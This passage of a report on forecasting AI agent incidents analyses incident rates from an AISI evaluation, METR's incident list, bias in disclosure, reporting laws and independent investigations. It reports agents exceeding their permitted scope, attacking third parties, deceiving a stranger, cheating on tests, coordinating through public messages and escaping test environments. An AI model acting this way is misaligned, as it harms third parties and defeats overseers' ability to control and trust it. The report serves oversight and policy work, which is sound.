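Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The interval is 4.5% to 14.4%. The calculation uses runs instead of actions because one run can contain several connected actions.

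The average does not show the large differences between models. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
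| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate might have been about 21%. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to act this way, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

The runs were not independent, although these calculations assume they were. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents reused them. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the ten runs went wrong independently and the other six followed from them. The rate of runs going wrong independently would then be 3.3%, with an interval of 1.3% to 8.1%. A forecaster could find the real number by checking which agents had read the messages before they acted.

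AISI counted the runs of this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, which also pushes the rate up. If most of AISI's other evaluations had no incidents, the rate across all of them would be lower. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should show how much lower.

### Why the rate does not apply to ordinary use

At a rate of 8.2%, a company with a million agent sessions a month would see actions of this kind in 82,000 of them. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Its agents had an attacker's task, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. It also gave the agents open internet access and did not specifically tell them to avoid deceiving people. Some agents wrongly believed they could solve the task only by going outside its scope, but others misbehaved even when they had what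 they needed to solve it properly.

Most of these conditions probably made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster can't divide AISI's rate by 100 to match the fall OpenAI found with its commercial harness, because the models and tasks were different. It would be better to rerun AISI's evaluation in a sealed environment and restore the normal conditions one at a time.

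Even if the rate in ordinary use were a ten-thousandth of AISI's, a million sessions would still produce about eight incidents.

### Counts without a denominator

Most published collections of incidents do not support a calculation like this. METR collected incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, and has kept adding to the list. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both used deception and exceeded its permitted scope.

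The 44 cases can't be used to calculate a rate because they don't come from a known number of runs. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. The list still shows what agents can do and gives monitoring teams specific behaviours to look for.

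Public incident databases have the same problem, since they mostly depend on voluntary reports and news stories. They also rarely include an agent's reasoning or full instructions, which investigators need to find the cause of an incident.

Companies disclosed more cases in the summer of 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's report that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed and had entered other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Meta also disclosed a smaller incident. Google gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report, but none of the list's 24 public cases comes from a Google document. To compare the companies, a forecaster would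 need to know how many similar runs each did and how thoroughly each searched them.

A report of no incidents also needs to state how many runs were examined. METR (2026) announced in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How much that result rules out depends on how many independent runs the scan covered.

### Selection, detection and disclosure

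A simple formula shows how the number of published incidents can mislead:

published incidents = N × r × d × s.

N is the number of runs, r the true incident rate, d the share of incidents that someone detects, and s the share of detected incidents that become public. Suppose two companies each have a million runs and an incident rate of 1 in 10,000, so each has 100 incidents. The first detects 50% of its incidents and publishes 40% of those, which gives 20 public cases. The second detects 10% and publishes 10% of those, which gives one, so the first company looks 20 times as dangerous because it detects and publishes more.

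Selection bias arises when people choose cases because they are striking, which makes the typical incident look more serious than it is. METR's review of its cheating cases has this bias, as does a newspaper's coverage when it reports an attack on a company but ignores a thousand attempts that failed at the first step.

Detection bias usually works in the opposite direction. None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, so these findings are reassuring only about the known cases. AISI noticed its own incident because the agent used Tor, which triggered an alert from general security monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so a less conspicuous agent might have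 continued for longer.

Disclosure bias arises because, as Tech Policy Press points out, developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more incidents or may just publish more detail about them. METR acknowledges it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

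All three biases can change over time. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, other organisations had good reason to search their old records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another independent tester both disclosed cases on 4 August. If a company doubles both its runs and the share of incidents it detects, its count quadruples even if its agents behave no worse. Forecasters can correct for this by asking companies for N and planting known incidents in the logs to estimate d. Estimating s is harder, because only the company knows what it left out.

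### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws can reduce disclosure bias, but they cover few incidents. The table summarises the main duties as legislators enacted them.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The Act does not require authorities to publish the reports |
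| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Neither requires publication of individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
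| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new state office |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The code of practice is voluntary, but it sets out how a company can comply with the EU AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

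AISI's case shows gaps in these laws. They require companies that develop models or supply AI systems to report incidents, but AISI only tested the models. Nobody was hurt in the case. California's rule on deception does not require an injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, and the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive a stranger. On a plain reading, California law would not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the case.

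California's duty to report AI incidents was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though there was no general federal duty. Because the attack injured nobody, whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how broadly regulators read California's rule on deception. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, which did not account for the California law. He supports federal bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

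At a U.S. Senate hearing on agent incidents on 30 September 2026, METR president Chris Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. The hearing ended without agreement. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it could also make them less willing to disclose those that do no visible harm.

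### A new collective capability that has done no harm

None of these laws clearly requires a report when a group of agents gains a dangerous ability but has not yet used it. Suppose agents from three companies learn to break into well-defended networks together, which none of them could do alone, but have done it only in simulations. Nobody has suffered harm, and no model has deceived its developer. Each company may also see only what its own agents did. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions outside any single organisation's controls, and include collective capabilities among their concerns.

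Under the EU's code, companies should update their risk reports when they have reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer could mention a new collective capability in either document, but only if it had noticed the capability and considered it serious enough to report.

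Lawmakers could instead base a reporting duty on test results. For example, a developer might have to report when a group of agents completes a listed dangerous task that a single agent fails with the same total budget. The rule would also have to require the test, or companies could avoid reporting by not running it. It would still miss groups whose agents belong to several companies, unless those companies agreed to a joint test.

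### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A report filed within 15 days can establish what happened but seldom why it happened. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that under the proposal, companies would log all incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

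Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether copies of a model colluded and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the company's planned remedy would address that cause.

This requires more access than outsiders usually get. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, developers would also run ablation tests, removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The results would be especially useful to forecasters, because a cause found in training is likely to affect other agents built on the same model.

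Time and cost are serious objections to full investigations. METR expects one to take weeks or months, and even the brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access. Hiring may be a tighter limit than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. METR suggests narrower initial investigations that could make the basic facts public sooner. It seems sensible to use these for most serious incidents and save full investigations for those with unexplained causes.

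Companies also object that investigators may reveal confidential information. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's review of its research speed. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could speed up other developers too and so increase the risk.

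The objection is reasonable for details of training methods, but much weaker for the number of runs or the conditions under which an agent misbehaved. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial solution. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers can then see how much they have to take on trust, even though they can't check the missing evidence.

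Access is the hardest problem because companies can refuse it or limit it. OpenAI, for example, restricted the Hugging Face investigation mainly to the week of the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first and will pay it directly, although the two already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that companies in this role should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

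Common Dreams describes a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence. The investigator would not need a company's invitation, but it would compete for the same few experts. Evidence could also be lost before it arrived unless companies had to preserve it. A rule could require companies to keep a sealed copy of any model involved in a serious incident and let only investigators run that copy.

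### Scoring and revising the forecast

Forecasters can learn more from an incident if they recorded a prediction beforehand. The record needs the elements of a testable forecast described at the start of this report, along with the assumptions behind the probability. AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of its incident, but it has not published a probability that anyone could score.

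Suppose a forecaster had looked at 1,000 runs with earlier models and found one unsanctioned attack. Assuming the same rate and independent runs, the chance of at least one attack in AISI's 122 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^122, or about 11%.

The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Since the event happened, the score is

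(0.11 − 1)² = 0.79.

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If the true chance of an event is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 10% scores 0.25.

A single bad score does not prove that a forecaster's method is wrong, but the number of affected runs provides further evidence. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of affected runs is 0.12, and ten would be almost impossible if the runs were independent.

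At least one assumption is therefore wrong, and the right correction depends on which. If the ten agents acted independently, the rate was about 80 times too low, and the forecaster should estimate separate rates for newer models and for tasks that look impossible. If one agent started and the others followed its messages, the original estimate for a first attack may have been reasonable. In that case, the mistake was ignoring possible spread, and the forecaster should predict the chance of a first attack and the number of followers separately. AISI's description suggests that some agents acted independently and others followed, and AISI could use its logs to determine which mattered more.

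Adding the new runs to the old ones would be a poor correction, because eleven incidents in 1,122 runs give a rate of about 1%. That is far below the rate AISI observed, and it hides any difference between generations of models. AISI made a similar mistake when it kept allowing open internet access after models had become more capable. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

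When forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, forecasters should shift the central estimate as well as widen the interval. Many recent capability forecasts were too low, so a forecaster who used the same methods should now expect faster progress. It helps to keep running the old method alongside the new one and compare their scores on later events, because a method revised to fit one famous incident may predict the next one worse.

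AISI's next results will need careful scoring because AISI is changing its tests. It plans to restrict internet access, monitor agents as they work and check that they can solve each task by the intended route. If another 122 runs produced no incidents, the upper limit on the rate would be about 2.5%, well below the 8.2% observed in July. But the fall could come from the new restrictions, from better models or from both. AISI could separate these effects by running the newer models under the July conditions, with a simulated internet in place of the real one. Forecasters could record a separate prediction for each set of conditions before the tests begin.
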